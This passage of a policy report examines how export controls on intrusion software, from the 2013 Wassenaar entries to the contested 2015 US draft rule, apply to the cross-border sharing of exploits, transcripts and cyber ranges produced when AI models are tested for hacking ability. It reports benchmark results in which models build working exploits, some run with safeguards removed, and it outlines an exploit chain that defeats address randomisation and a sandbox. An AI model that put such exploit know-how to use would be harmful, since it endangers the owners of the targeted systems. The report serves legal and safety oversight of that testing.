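# Export controls on intrusion software and the cross-border sharing of AI-generated exploits

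## What export controls cover and what an AI hacking test produces

Export controls are laws that let a government require a license before certain goods, software or technical information go abroad. They apply to weapons and to dual-use items, which the British government's guidance, *UK strategic export controls*, describes as goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. The dual-use lists include lasers and aircraft electronics. Since 2013, they have also included tools for creating, delivering or controlling intrusion software, the legal term for software that gets past a computer's protections to take or change data or run an outsider's instructions.

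AI models now write exploits, which are code or inputs that use a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner did not allow. Government bodies such as the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measure how well models do this. They work with foreign counterparts, AI companies and outside testing firms. Export law may apply whenever one of these bodies sends a file across a border or explains a result to a foreign colleague.

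### From a list to a license

Dual-use controls start from a list, which in the United States is the Commerce Control List. It is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. According to BIS's *Part 732*, which sets out the steps for exporters to follow, five facts determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as supporting a weapons program.

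Suppose a testing firm in Virginia wants to email exploit code to an institute in London. The firm first checks whether the code is subject to the EAR, since published software, for example, generally is not. If it is, the firm looks for a matching entry on the Commerce Control List. The entry lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security, and a separate table, the Country Chart, shows an "X" where a reason requires a license for a given country. If the United Kingdom has an "X" for any of the listed reasons, the firm needs a license unless an exception in the regulations applies. Code that matches no entry is labeled EAR99 and in many cases needs no license, according to the BIS guide for exporters. The firm still has to check the recipient and the intended use, because the prohibitions on certain end users and end uses also cover unlisted items.

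Exporters are responsible for classifying their items and determining whether they need a license. They may ask BIS for a classification, which BIS must provide, but a firm that misclassifies an item on its own must still get any license the item needed. British law puts the same burden on exporters and makes it a crime to export a controlled item without the correct license. Usually, then, an engineer or company lawyer decides how to classify a hacking transcript, and no official reads it before it leaves the country. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI points out that authorities have far more trouble detecting transfers of software and know-how than shipments of goods, and that some researchers may not realize they are exporters.

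### Emails, conversations and deemed exports

BIS's *Part 734* defines an export as any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner". That includes emailing an attachment abroad, letting a colleague in London download a file from an American server, and carrying a laptop onto an international flight. The International Trade Administration, a US trade agency, warns businesses not to assume that emailing software or sending something to a friendly country frees them from checking the export rules.

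An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If a foreign person in the United States inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or receives it in speech or writing, the regulations call this a "release". US law treats such a release as a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* lists US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", a status that covers certain refugees, as exempt from the rule.

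"Technology" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. The international definition that Brockmann quotes limits it to specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. The deemed-export rule also covers source code, the text a programmer writes, but not object code, the machine-ready form. If a British visitor reads the source code of a controlled exploit on a screen in Virginia, that counts as an export to Britain. If the visitor only watches the compiled program run and learns nothing about how it works, no deemed export has occurred, although emailing the same compiled file to London would be an ordinary export. Sharing a password that opens such material can require the same authorization as sending the material.

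American-origin software also stays subject to US jurisdiction under the EAR wherever it is. If the institute in London forwards the exploit to a contractor in Japan, the transfer is a "reexport" under the EAR. The institute then has to comply with both American and British rules, and complying with one country's law is no defense to violating the other's.

The main exclusions from the EAR are for work that is shared openly. They cover published information and software, as well as information that arises from fundamental research, which BIS describes as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. A university team that intends to publish everything therefore has a good chance of staying outside the regulations. A government institute that has written a dangerous exploit has good reason to keep it secret, but it then loses the exclusion for published material.

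### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The British and American lists overlap because both governments draw on lists negotiated in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that has operated since 1996. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page names 42 participating states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, every EU member except Cyprus, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. China is not a member. Decisions require consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a change to the lists.

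The WTO, in an account of international export rules, calls the Wassenaar Arrangement's decisions "politically binding", but they have no legal force until a member writes them into its own legislation. A firm in Virginia is therefore bound by the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which adopt most of the agreed wording and add American exceptions and conditions, rather than by the Arrangement itself. Each member also decides alone whether to permit a given transfer. Two governments can therefore apply the same wording to the same exploit and reach different answers, and a partnership between their institutes has to comply with both.

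### What a hacking test leaves behind

An AI cyber evaluation gives a model a vulnerable computer system to attack and records what happens. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design, KEX-bench. It uses real, publicly known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels, the core of each operating system. The model works on an isolated virtual machine with tools for running and debugging code, and each run has a limit of 200 or 300 tool calls. A separate checker decides whether the attack worked. In the Windows tasks, the checker picks a fresh memory location and a fresh number, and the model succeeds only if its code writes exactly that number there, so merely crashing the system does not count.

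Tests of this general kind can leave six products, and they raise different legal questions.

1. A flaw report describes a weakness in a piece of software, often with an input that triggers it. The people who can repair the flaw may live anywhere, so the natural foreign recipient is the software's maintainer, or a national cyber agency that has to warn its own hospitals and utilities. Even a test built on old flaws can turn up others. In the 898 tasks of Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke into 90 targets, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview into 69, by some route other than the flaw that the task had named.

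2. A working exploit goes further. As Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain, a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, whereas an exploit turns the bug into control. In one ExploitGym run the older GPT-5.4 began with a five-line script that produced a harmless error in the released version of Google's V8 browser engine, and finished with a file that ran a program on the target without permission. Defenders abroad want such files in order to judge how severe a flaw is, decide what to patch first and test whether a protection holds. Attackers want them for the obvious reason.

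3. A transcript or write-up shows how the model built the exploit. KEX-bench logs every tool call, the model's output and the checker's replies. Outside scientists need this record to rule out cheating: Anthropic ran its own models on a benchmark called ExploitBench and then gave all the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them. But a transcript can also teach. In one of those runs Mythos Preview carried out an attack plan that Seunghyun Lee, one of the authors, had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complex, and no public information on the technique existed. Transcripts of failed attempts carry some risk as well, since Wang and colleagues warn that sophisticated attackers could complete a partial one.

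4. The test harness is the program that connects the model to its tools, runs it on the task and records what it does. A partner institute wants the same harness because scores depend on it. In KEX-bench, with an existing proof of concept supplied, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of 25 Linux tasks when it ran inside the coding program Claude Code and 10 when it ran inside OpenCode. These were single attempts, so the exact gap means little, but two institutes with different harnesses can easily disagree about the same model. Some harnesses are already public. Cheng and colleagues released one for attacks on smart contracts, the self-executing programs that hold cryptocurrency.

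5. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models can practice a whole attack. UK AISI describes its ranges as expert-built networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities, arranged so that one step of the attack leads to the next. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes an attacker through 32 steps in a corporate network. A foreign institute would save itself months of specialist work by borrowing one. It would probably also want the attack scripts that go with the range, because they show that the route is passable.

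6. The scores say how often the model succeeded, how fast and at what cost. Ministries want them to judge a model's danger, and developers want them before a release. They reveal almost nothing about how to break into anything. The difficulty is that a skeptical partner may not accept a score without the transcript behind it, and then the request for the least sensitive product becomes a request for a much more sensitive one.

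### How many exploits there are

AI models produce enough working exploits in tests for export controls to matter. In the main experiment of ExploitGym, an academic study from May 2026, seven models each attempted all 898 tasks with a two-hour limit and the targets' standard defenses switched off. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 for 120. Together, the seven models produced 369 exploits of the intended flaws in roughly 6,300 recorded attempts. With the defenses back on, Mythos Preview succeeded on only 45 of its 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on only 21 of its 120.

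*ExploitBench* (2026), by Lee and David Brumley, kept the defenses on from the start and used 41 known flaws in V8. In its main series of runs, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of them to run code of its choosing, work for which Google pays human researchers $10,000 a bug. Four months later, in September, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on the same benchmark. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model stated that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

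By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. It completed one of them, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts. Neither network had defenders. Simpler work does not require a restricted model. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), tested publicly available Claude models on hacking exercises. Most human participants using 2025 chatbots had failed the harder ones. The models solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

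One reason to send an exploit abroad, rather than have the recipient generate it again with a model, is that testers often work with safeguards removed. Wang and colleagues got their results under special access programs, and when they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit in any task. An institute or contractor with privileged access can therefore hold material that an ordinary customer in another country could not easily generate. Private firms also hold such material. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a run in which the model found and exploited a flaw on an up-to-date phone that let an app with permission to read text messages change or delete them.

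### The question of sharing

Cross-border work of this kind is already routine. ExploitGym brought together American universities, a Max Planck institute in Germany and staff of three AI companies. KEX-bench has an author at South Korea's defense ministry, and UK AISI and CAISI have jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. The legal position is less settled. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that effective sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about what security-related information companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so even companies with extensive legal resources are among those seeking guidance.

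After an AI hacking test, an institute holds flaw reports, exploits, transcripts, harnesses, ranges and scores. For each of the six, it must decide whether it may lawfully send the material to an institute or contractor in another country, and whether it needs a license first.

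## The 2013 Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

In December 2013, the 41 states then in the Wassenaar Arrangement added hacking tools to their list of dual-use items. Pressure for the change had grown since the Arab uprisings, when documents from fallen governments revealed that Western companies had supplied surveillance technology to authoritarian states. *Uncontrolled Global Surveillance* (Maurer, Omanovic and Wagner, 2014) names Assad's Syria and Gaddafi's Libya among the destinations. Companies in the United States, France and the United Kingdom later faced legal challenges. The paper also quotes a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that the market for surveillance tools grew from almost nothing in 2001 to about $5 billion a year in 2011.

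FinFisher, from the British company Gamma International, and Remote Control System (RCS), from the Italian company Hacking Team, dominated the debate. Both products let a police force or intelligence agency secretly read and control a person's computer or phone. Hacking Team promised in its brochures to get past antivirus programs and personal firewalls, and FinFisher's advertising mentioned 40 antivirus systems. Privacy International, a London campaign group, quoted both in a statement republished by the free-expression network IFEX (2013). Britain already restricted exports of FinFisher, but only through older controls on encryption, which the product used. Maurer and colleagues thought this was a poor substitute because they expected governments to keep relaxing the encryption rules.

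Britain and France each proposed export controls in 2013. The French proposal covered equipment that searches the traffic of a national-scale network for particular people and maps their contacts. It became a telecommunications entry, 5.A.1.j. The British proposal, on "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)", led to the intrusion software entries. Wassenaar members adopted both at their Vienna meeting on December 3 and 4.

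The campaigners had argued from human rights, but the members cited security. Their public statement, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), describes the new items as ones that "under certain conditions, may be detrimental to international and regional security and stability". John King, a British export control official, mentioned criminal and state cyberattacks and companies that build hacking toolkits in his slides for the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). Maurer and colleagues point out that the Arrangement does not oblige its members to consider human rights in licensing decisions. The entries do not mention repression or the buyer, so a tool that fits the wording is on the list whether the customer is a secret police force or a hospital's security team. The customer matters only when a government applies its licensing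 rules.

### The three entries

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) lists three new entries in the computer category and one new definition. The Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015) still used the 2013 wording, but members had narrowed that wording by the end of 2017.

Entries 4.A.5 (equipment) and 4.D.4 (software) cover attack tooling "specially designed or modified" to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. Entry 4.E.1.c covers exploit know-how, listed as "technology" for the "development" of intrusion software. The American list numbers the same entries 4A005, 4D004 and 4E001.c.

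In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Collin Anderson assigned the products in the FinFisher and Hacking Team catalogs to the control list entries. He found no product to place under 4.E.1.c and suggested that, for that entry, authorities focus on the consulting that vendors provide before and during a deployment.

| Product | What it does | Entry, according to Anderson |
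|---|---|---|
| FinFly ISP; Hacking Team's Network Injector | Infects a target over a network | 4.A.5 |
| FinUSB | Infects a device through a local connection | 4.A.5 |
| FinFly Web | Infects a target over a network (sold as software) | 4.D.4 |
| FinSpy Master; RCS Server | Communicates with infected devices | 4.D.4 |
| FinSpy Agent; RCS Console | Lets an operator control the spyware | 4.D.4 |
| FinSpy and RCS, the spyware on the target's device | Takes data and carries out instructions | None |

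The Wassenaar Arrangement counts training, working knowledge and consulting as "technology", as well as plans and manuals, so someone can transfer it over the phone. "Development" means every stage before serial production, including design research and the testing of prototypes. Since exploits don't go through serial production, this definition probably covers nearly all the work of writing one.

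Entry 4.E.1.c covers only development, not production or use, which Anderson reads as a sign of careful drafting. But two general entries in the same category automatically apply to the new tools. Entry 4.D.1.a covers software for developing or producing them, and 4.E.1.a covers technology for developing, producing or using them. A detailed operating manual for FinSpy Master can therefore need a license, even though the spyware it manages is not on the list.

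### The definition, part by part

All three entries depend on the definition of "intrusion software". A program qualifies only if it was designed or modified to get around a computer's defenses and also does one of two kinds of harm.

The program can get around defenses by avoiding detection or by defeating a protection. Detection here means "monitoring tools" such as antivirus products, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. Protections, or "protective countermeasures", are techniques meant to ensure that code runs safely, and the list names three:

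- Data Execution Prevention stops a computer from running stored data as if it were a program.
- Address Space Layout Randomisation puts the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker does not know where to aim.
- Sandboxing confines a program, such as a browser tab, so that a break-in there does not reach the rest of the machine.

These are only examples. The members have agreed that any list introduced by "such as" is illustrative, so other protections count too.

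The program must also either take or change data on the device, or alter the normal course of another program so that it runs instructions from outside. Spyware typically does the first and an exploit the second. The device can be any computer or network-capable device, including a phone or smart meter.

The definition does not mention malice or lack of consent. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, may use the same software as a thief. The main limit is the phrase "specially designed or modified", whose meaning is uncertain. Anderson treats it as a defined term that raises the threshold for control, but the list's definitions do not include it. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* notes that most countries have no definition either. The definition of intrusion software probably does not cover a general-purpose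 program that happens to be useful in a break-in. In closer cases, each government decides for itself.

Three groups of products are excluded by name:

- hypervisors (programs that run virtual machines), debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which researchers use to take software apart and see how it works;
- digital rights management software, which restricts the copying of films, music and games;
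- software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover equipment.

Without the exclusions, some of the excluded products might have qualified as intrusion software, since a debugger, for example, is designed to interfere with another program as it runs. According to King's slides for the Wassenaar Arrangement, tools and know-how specifically for the excluded products are also free of control. The exclusions do not cover exploits or penetration-testing tools. Privacy International found it unclear why the experts had exempted debuggers but not explicitly exempted security research products.

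### Why intrusion software itself is not on the list

The members defined intrusion software but did not control it. King's slides for the Wassenaar Arrangement give two reasons: each instance of such software is different, and every infected device would be a potential export violation. A traveler who flew from Paris to New York with spyware on her phone would have exported a controlled item without knowing it. Privacy International, which had spoken with experts involved in the negotiations, added that controlling the malware itself would have hindered researchers and antivirus companies, which share samples of it.

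King's examples are consistent with this. Malware samples and bug bounty reports, for which companies pay people who find flaws in their products, are not controlled. A commercial malware toolkit for the police is controlled, and so is penetration-testing software unless it is open source. However, these are an official's explanations and are not in the control list itself.

FinFisher's spyware is easy to tell apart from its tooling, because the spyware sits on the target's phone and the tooling sits on the customer's server. An exploit is harder to classify. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) distinguishes the exploit, which compromises a system, from malware, which attackers install on a system they have already compromised. If the exploit counts as intrusion software, the finished file is not on the control list. But an exploit meant to install separate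 spyware also seems to fall under 4.D.4, which covers software for the "delivery" of intrusion software.

The 2013 text does not settle whether the controls cover exploits. Privacy International and Anderson both concluded that they do not, for different reasons. Privacy International argued that an item is not controlled merely because it could help develop or deliver intrusion software. That argument works for a general exploit, but less well for one written to install a particular spy program. Anderson argued that the definition does not cover the exploit market at all, because exploitation need not lead to intrusion. This is hard to reconcile with the wording, which refers to making a program run instructions supplied from outside, as many exploits do.

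Under these controls, a laboratory may also be free to send a finished exploit abroad yet need a license to share the know-how for writing it. This distinction is less clear for source code, because the Wassenaar Arrangement lets each government control source code as software alone or as both software and technology. A government that chooses both could treat an exploit's annotated source code as know-how.

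### Two examples

Suppose a researcher writes a short web page that crashes a browser by making it use memory it has already released. The page is not intrusion software, because it doesn't hide from antivirus products or defeat any protection, and it doesn't take data or run outside instructions. A plain report of the bug is not exploit know-how either. It becomes exploit know-how if it also explains how to turn the crash into control of the browser, because that is information for developing intrusion software. Anderson also places fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, outside the controls.

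Suppose the researcher improves the page. It first leaks an address from the browser's memory, which defeats address randomization, then makes the browser jump to code that the page supplied, and finally breaks out of the sandbox. The page now meets the definition of intrusion software, because it defeats two of the listed protections and runs instructions supplied from outside. The page itself is still not on the control list, unless a government regards it as a delivery tool. But an unpublished account of how to build it falls under 4.E.1.c, and software built to produce such pages on demand, or to plant them on websites, falls under 4.D.4.

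Whether an exploit meets the definition may depend as much on the test machine's defenses as on the flaw it exploits. An exploit that makes no attempt to hide and works only when the target's defenses are switched off, as they were in the main ExploitGym experiment, defeats no protection. It may therefore fall outside the definition even if it can run any code its author chooses.

### Exemptions for published work and basic research

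General notes at the front of the list exempt software and technology, but not equipment, if they are "in the public domain", meaning available "without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination". Copyright does not count as such a restriction. An unpublished write-up that one institute sends another in confidence does not qualify.

Software is also exempt if anyone can buy it through ordinary retail channels and install it without substantial help from the supplier. Anderson applies this exemption to Metasploit, a widely used penetration-testing program, and to cheap spyware for watching spouses or children. FinFisher and RCS do not qualify because their makers sold them only to governments and supported them after the sale.

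Technology has an additional exemption for "basic scientific research", which the Wassenaar Arrangement defines as work done "principally to acquire new knowledge of the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts", without a primarily practical aim. The American exclusion for fundamental research depends instead on openness. Under the Wassenaar test, a study of why a class of memory errors occurs might qualify, but a project to break a particular browser would probably not, because its aim is practical. The note on software has no matching exemption, so a university that builds an attack tool during basic research must publish the tool or find another ground for sending it abroad.

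### What supporters hoped for and what worried them

In a statement carried by IFEX, Privacy International cautiously welcomed the controls after two years of campaigning. The group saw them as a foundation to build on and hoped governments would use them to curb a trade that helped repress people around the world. Anderson was optimistic for a practical reason. He argued that because police spyware needs constant updates and support, its maker can track where it is and who is using it, which is harder with most controlled goods. In May 2014 he joined Access Now, Internews, Reporters Without Borders and the Open Technology Institute in *Recommendations for the Implementation of the 2013 Wassenaar Arrangement Changes* (2014), which applauded the US government for acting against the spread of surveillance tools.

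Commentators also saw a danger for security research. In a statement published by IFEX, Privacy International called the definitions of intrusion software overly broad and warned that they could catch more products than intended. In *More Details Emerge on Multilateral Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (Export Law Blog, 2013), export lawyer Clif Burns said he thought they covered most malware and perhaps even antivirus programs. The concern about antivirus programs seems exaggerated, since the definition lists them among the monitoring tools that intrusion software evades. Penetration testing was a more serious worry. The law firm WilmerHale warned in *Support Continues to Build for New Export Controls on Cyber Monitoring Technologies* that controls on penetration testing products could burden American companies that developed software abroad or sold it there without a license.

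These fears had a precedent in the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when the technology industry and its allies fought for years to loosen American export controls on encryption. Maurer and colleagues say the experience left technical experts very wary of export controls in general. Officials assured Privacy International that they had never meant to catch legitimate research tools. The group found this plausible, partly because Britain was spending £860 million over five years on cybersecurity and wanted to export its products. But it recognized that each state would interpret the text for itself, and it criticized governments for not consulting more widely beforehand. It promised to campaign "vigorously" against any control on security research products.

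## The 2015 US proposal, the researchers' objections and the 2017 changes

The 2013 controls were still not part of American law when BIS published its plan for adopting them, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, in the Federal Register on May 20, 2015. BIS usually issues Wassenaar changes as final rules, but this time it published a draft for comment and admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have.

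### What BIS proposed

The draft adopted the Wassenaar entries on attack tools and exploit know-how, along with the entry France had proposed on network surveillance equipment. A company would have needed a license to send any of these items to a country other than Canada. The same requirement would have applied to reexports, transfers between two recipients in one foreign country, and deemed exports to foreign staff in the United States.

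BIS also withheld most of the exceptions that let exporters skip an application:

- Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers many shipments to allied countries;
- TSR, for technology and software whose recipients give written assurances about where it will go;
- the mass-market provision, for software on general sale;
- the encryption exception, for items that BIS already controlled because they contain encryption, as some penetration-testing products do.

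Part of the exception for governments remained, mainly for exports by, to or on behalf of US agencies. A US government laboratory could therefore probably have sent an exploit write-up to London without a license, but a private firm acting for itself would have needed one.

BIS promised favorable review of applications involving American companies and their subsidiaries outside certain countries of concern, business partners under contract in a group of friendly countries, and government users in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would decide other applications case by case, with human rights among the considerations.

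BIS would have started from a presumption of denial for products that "have or support" rootkit or zero-day capabilities. A rootkit hides on a machine and keeps privileged control of it. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. BIS worded the presumption as an exception to the favorable policy, so it apparently applied even to a request from the British government. Applicants would have had to explain how their product excluded such functions, or state that it had them, and BIS could have asked for the source code.

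### Who objected

The official docket holds 264 comments. Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary of commerce responsible for export rules, told Congress that almost all of them were negative. *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (Wolf, 2016) gives the count as more than 260, while other speakers at the same hearing put it at about 300 or more.

The companies complained mainly about the number of licenses they would need. Google expected to need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, according to Martin and Willis (2015), an export lawyer and a security specialist at the company. Symantec, then the largest security software company, forecast about 1,000 new licenses, compared with fewer than a dozen a year at the time (McGuire 2016, *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of Cheri F. McGuire*). Microsoft estimated "hundreds or thousands" (Goodwin 2016, *Written Testimony of Cristin Flynn Goodwin*).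 These forecasts came from interested parties who read the draft broadly, and nobody could check them because the rule never took effect. But BIS had no forecast of its own to compare them with.

Academic researchers objected before there was a US draft. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014) criticized the arrangement's definitions. Goodwin quoted a later version of the paper to make the point that ordinary software engineering relies on the same techniques as malware. Katie Moussouris of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs, told SC Magazine that the controls would work as a "dragnet" for useful tools.

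Civil liberties groups also objected. Access, the Open Technology Institute and Collin Anderson, all early supporters of the controls, filed joint comments in July 2015 with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Human Rights Watch and the Center for Democracy & Technology. *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019) cites those comments as an example of the worry that overly broad wording would chill legitimate research.

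In December 2015, 125 members of Congress took up the objections in a letter to Susan Rice, the president's national security adviser. The White House promised more consultation, according to Defense Daily's *White House Promises More Consultations In Response To House Wassenaar Cyber Worries* (2016). Two House subcommittees questioned officials and companies at a hearing on January 12, 2016 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Wassenaar*, 2017). Ann Ganzer, who led the American delegation at Wassenaar, testified that the negotiators thought they had agreed to a narrow control and were surprised by the industry's reaction. Wolf said Commerce had shown the original idea to its industry advisory committees, which raised no objection. McGuire answered that, as far as she knew, those committees had included no cybersecurity companies and had seen different wording from the adopted text.

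### Bug reports

Google argued in its comments that nobody should need a license to report a bug to the people who can fix it. BIS had already addressed this subject in its published FAQ on the draft. According to Martin and Willis, BIS's position was that it would not control information about a vulnerability, including its causes, but they doubted that this was always true.

BIS's draft supports their doubt, because it gave "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation" of computers as an example of exploit know-how. A report that said only where the flaw was would not have been controlled. But reports often go further and include exploit know-how. According to Wolf's summary of the comments, a company cannot judge the risk or design a full repair without discussing exactly how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a computer.

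EFF (2015) found what looked like a contradiction in BIS's answers. BIS said in one answer that a researcher could send a software maker working proof-of-concept code without a license, and in another that information on preparing an exploit for delivery was controlled. The two answers can be reconciled formally, because the code is software and the information is technology, and the 2013 text left finished intrusion software off the list. But people who can read an exploit's source code can often learn from it how to build one.

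Researchers could have avoided the license requirement by publishing everything, because published information falls outside the regulations. Iain Mulholland, head of product security at the software company VMware, pointed out that attackers would then learn of the flaw at the same time as his engineers. This was the strongest objection, because the draft put a heavier burden on researchers who warned the software's maker privately than on those who posted the exploit online.

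### Speed

Microsoft needed 6 to 10 hours to prepare an ordinary license application, which BIS had estimated would take 58 minutes. Microsoft expected to wait about 30 days for an answer, or 90 days or more in complex cases. These delays are too long for a company under attack. Goodwin added that Microsoft could not apply in advance, because it would not know which flaw it would be discussing, with whom, or in which country.

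The draft had no exception for emergencies. BIS expected to issue broad licenses for certain recipients and destinations, which might have covered a company's regular partners. Those licenses would have done little for a stranger who emails a company about a new flaw, and Wolf acknowledged that many people who find flaws are unknown to the industry until they report one.

The argument was stronger than some of the examples used to support it. McGuire cited Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, and said Symantec saw a surge of attacks within four hours of its announcement. But by then much of the relevant information was public and therefore outside the regulations. The Department of Homeland Security had also warned response teams abroad about Heartbleed, and the surviving exception for the US government would probably have covered those warnings. Delay would have mattered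 most in private work on a flaw before its announcement.

### Sharing inside a company

Software companies hand security work from one time zone to another so that it can continue around the clock. Mulholland described a flaw that a researcher in Poland had reported through a Dutch parent company. VMware's response team in the United States and Canada handled it, and a team in India wrote the fix. Mulholland counted a license for sharing from the United States to Canada, although BIS had exempted it. He did not count one for India, which would have been required if the American staff sent exploit know-how there.

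The draft had no exception for transfers within a company, so sharing a controlled item with a foreign subsidiary would have required a license. BIS would have looked favorably on an application to share with a subsidiary in a country such as Germany, unless the item had zero-day capabilities. The companies' security teams mostly work on zero-days, which McGuire testified make up most of what penetration testing finds. The rule would therefore have mainly added paperwork for routine material, but BIS would probably have refused licenses for the teams' most urgent work.

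McGuire exaggerated in saying that American staff would need a license for anything beyond a "cursory conversation" about new vulnerabilities with a colleague who was not a US citizen. The deemed-export rule exempts permanent residents, and a conversation about a flaw is not controlled if it leaves out how to exploit it.

### Penetration testing and spyware

Symantec argued that no technical description could separate penetration-testing tools from criminals' tools, because the difference lies in the user's intent. McGuire said the State Department had repeatedly refused to discuss intent.

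Researchers who objected that the draft covered penetration testing tools had read it correctly. BIS wrote in it that the tooling entries "include network penetration testing products". Officials described the target more narrowly when they testified. Ganzer spoke of software suites that work without the system owner's knowledge, and Wolf of software that gains access "covertly". The definition contains no such limit and does not mention consent.

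Wolf named Hacking Team, Gamma and the French firm Vupen as companies whose products the drafters had in mind. In the same statement, he repeated the usual reason for leaving intrusion software itself off the list, which was the risk to owners of infected devices, and he included "exploits" among the things that might infect them. His testimony is good evidence that US officials did not regard a finished exploit as controlled. That makes Vupen an odd example, because it was known for selling exploits and sold little else. Wolf's statement does not explain how officials expected the controls to reach it.

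Symantec also worried about antivirus products, because they hook into the operating system much as a rootkit does and BIS had not defined "rootkit". But the denial policy applied only to items on the list, and to be listed, an antivirus product would have had to qualify as attack tooling. The comments that Wolf summarized gave a better reason to worry about malware recovery tools. These tools interact with malware to recover an infected machine, and the 2013 text covered software for "communication with" intrusion software.

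### The case for keeping the controls

Privacy International (2018) defended the purpose of the controls but accepted that the proposed rule had caused serious and widespread concern. It argued that the unregulated sale of surveillance technology endangers human rights, and that export rules must keep up with new technology to remain useful and must also protect security research.

Both sides used Hacking Team as evidence. Goodwin told the House hearing that, after hackers published the company's emails in 2015, it emerged that its software had gone to Ethiopia and Sudan, and that Italy had licensed the company to export. McGuire called the Italian license a blanket permission and took it as proof that the controls did not work. It could equally show that Italy was not applying them seriously. The EU's version of the controls took effect only on December 31, 2014, so any earlier sales cannot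 show that they failed.

Vann Van Diepen of the State Department argued that governments have controlled dual-use software for decades. He compared hacking tools to dangerous germs, which governments find worth controlling even though people can dig them up in their own backyards. He also said that most other members had applied the new entries for more than a year "without apparent controversy"; Ganzer put the number at 31. Mulholland said this was because those countries had no security industry worth harming, but a more likely explanation is that they were more lenient. Goodwin thought other members' licensing looked permissive, and McGuire said Japan had exempted nearly every conceivable security product.

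### The harms people reported at the time

The best-known case is Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in which hackers win money for breaking into phones. HP's Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to manufacturers, was due to hold it in Tokyo in November 2015. On September 2, the organizer, Ruiu, announced that HP had pulled out because of Japan's version of the controls (Ruiu, 2015, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*).

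HP's withdrawal and its reason are well documented. In a statement to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*, the company cited the difficulty of getting "real-time import/export licenses" in Wassenaar countries. Jewel Timpe, a research manager at HP, confirmed to Threatpost that the company had decided a couple of months earlier, after consulting its lawyers. Other details are less secure:

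- The claim that HP's lawyers spent more than $1 million studying the rules comes from Ruiu, whom Goodin (2015), in *Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions*, quoted, and not from HP.
- Goodwin told Congress that a conference had been "cancelled". Ruiu's post says that the contest would continue without HP, and he was looking for new sponsors.
- The American draft was not the cause, since it had no legal force. HP was worried about Japanese law, which McGuire described as unusually generous to security work.

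The episode shows that uncertainty alone can stop a cautious company, though Japan might have granted a license. According to the head of Vupen, the organizers had given contestants a similar warning before that spring's Pwn2Own in Vancouver, telling them that exploits were export-controlled and that they should consult lawyers. Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015* (2015) took this account from another news site. HP still sponsored that contest.

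The evidence for other harms is thinner. Goodwin cited a news report about a British student who restricted part of a dissertation on defeating a Microsoft security tool. McGuire testified that Symantec was holding back a product in one country while its lawyers worked out what to do, and that other American companies were withdrawing from international research. She named neither the product nor most of the companies. None of these cases involved a government refusing a license.

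### Back to Wassenaar

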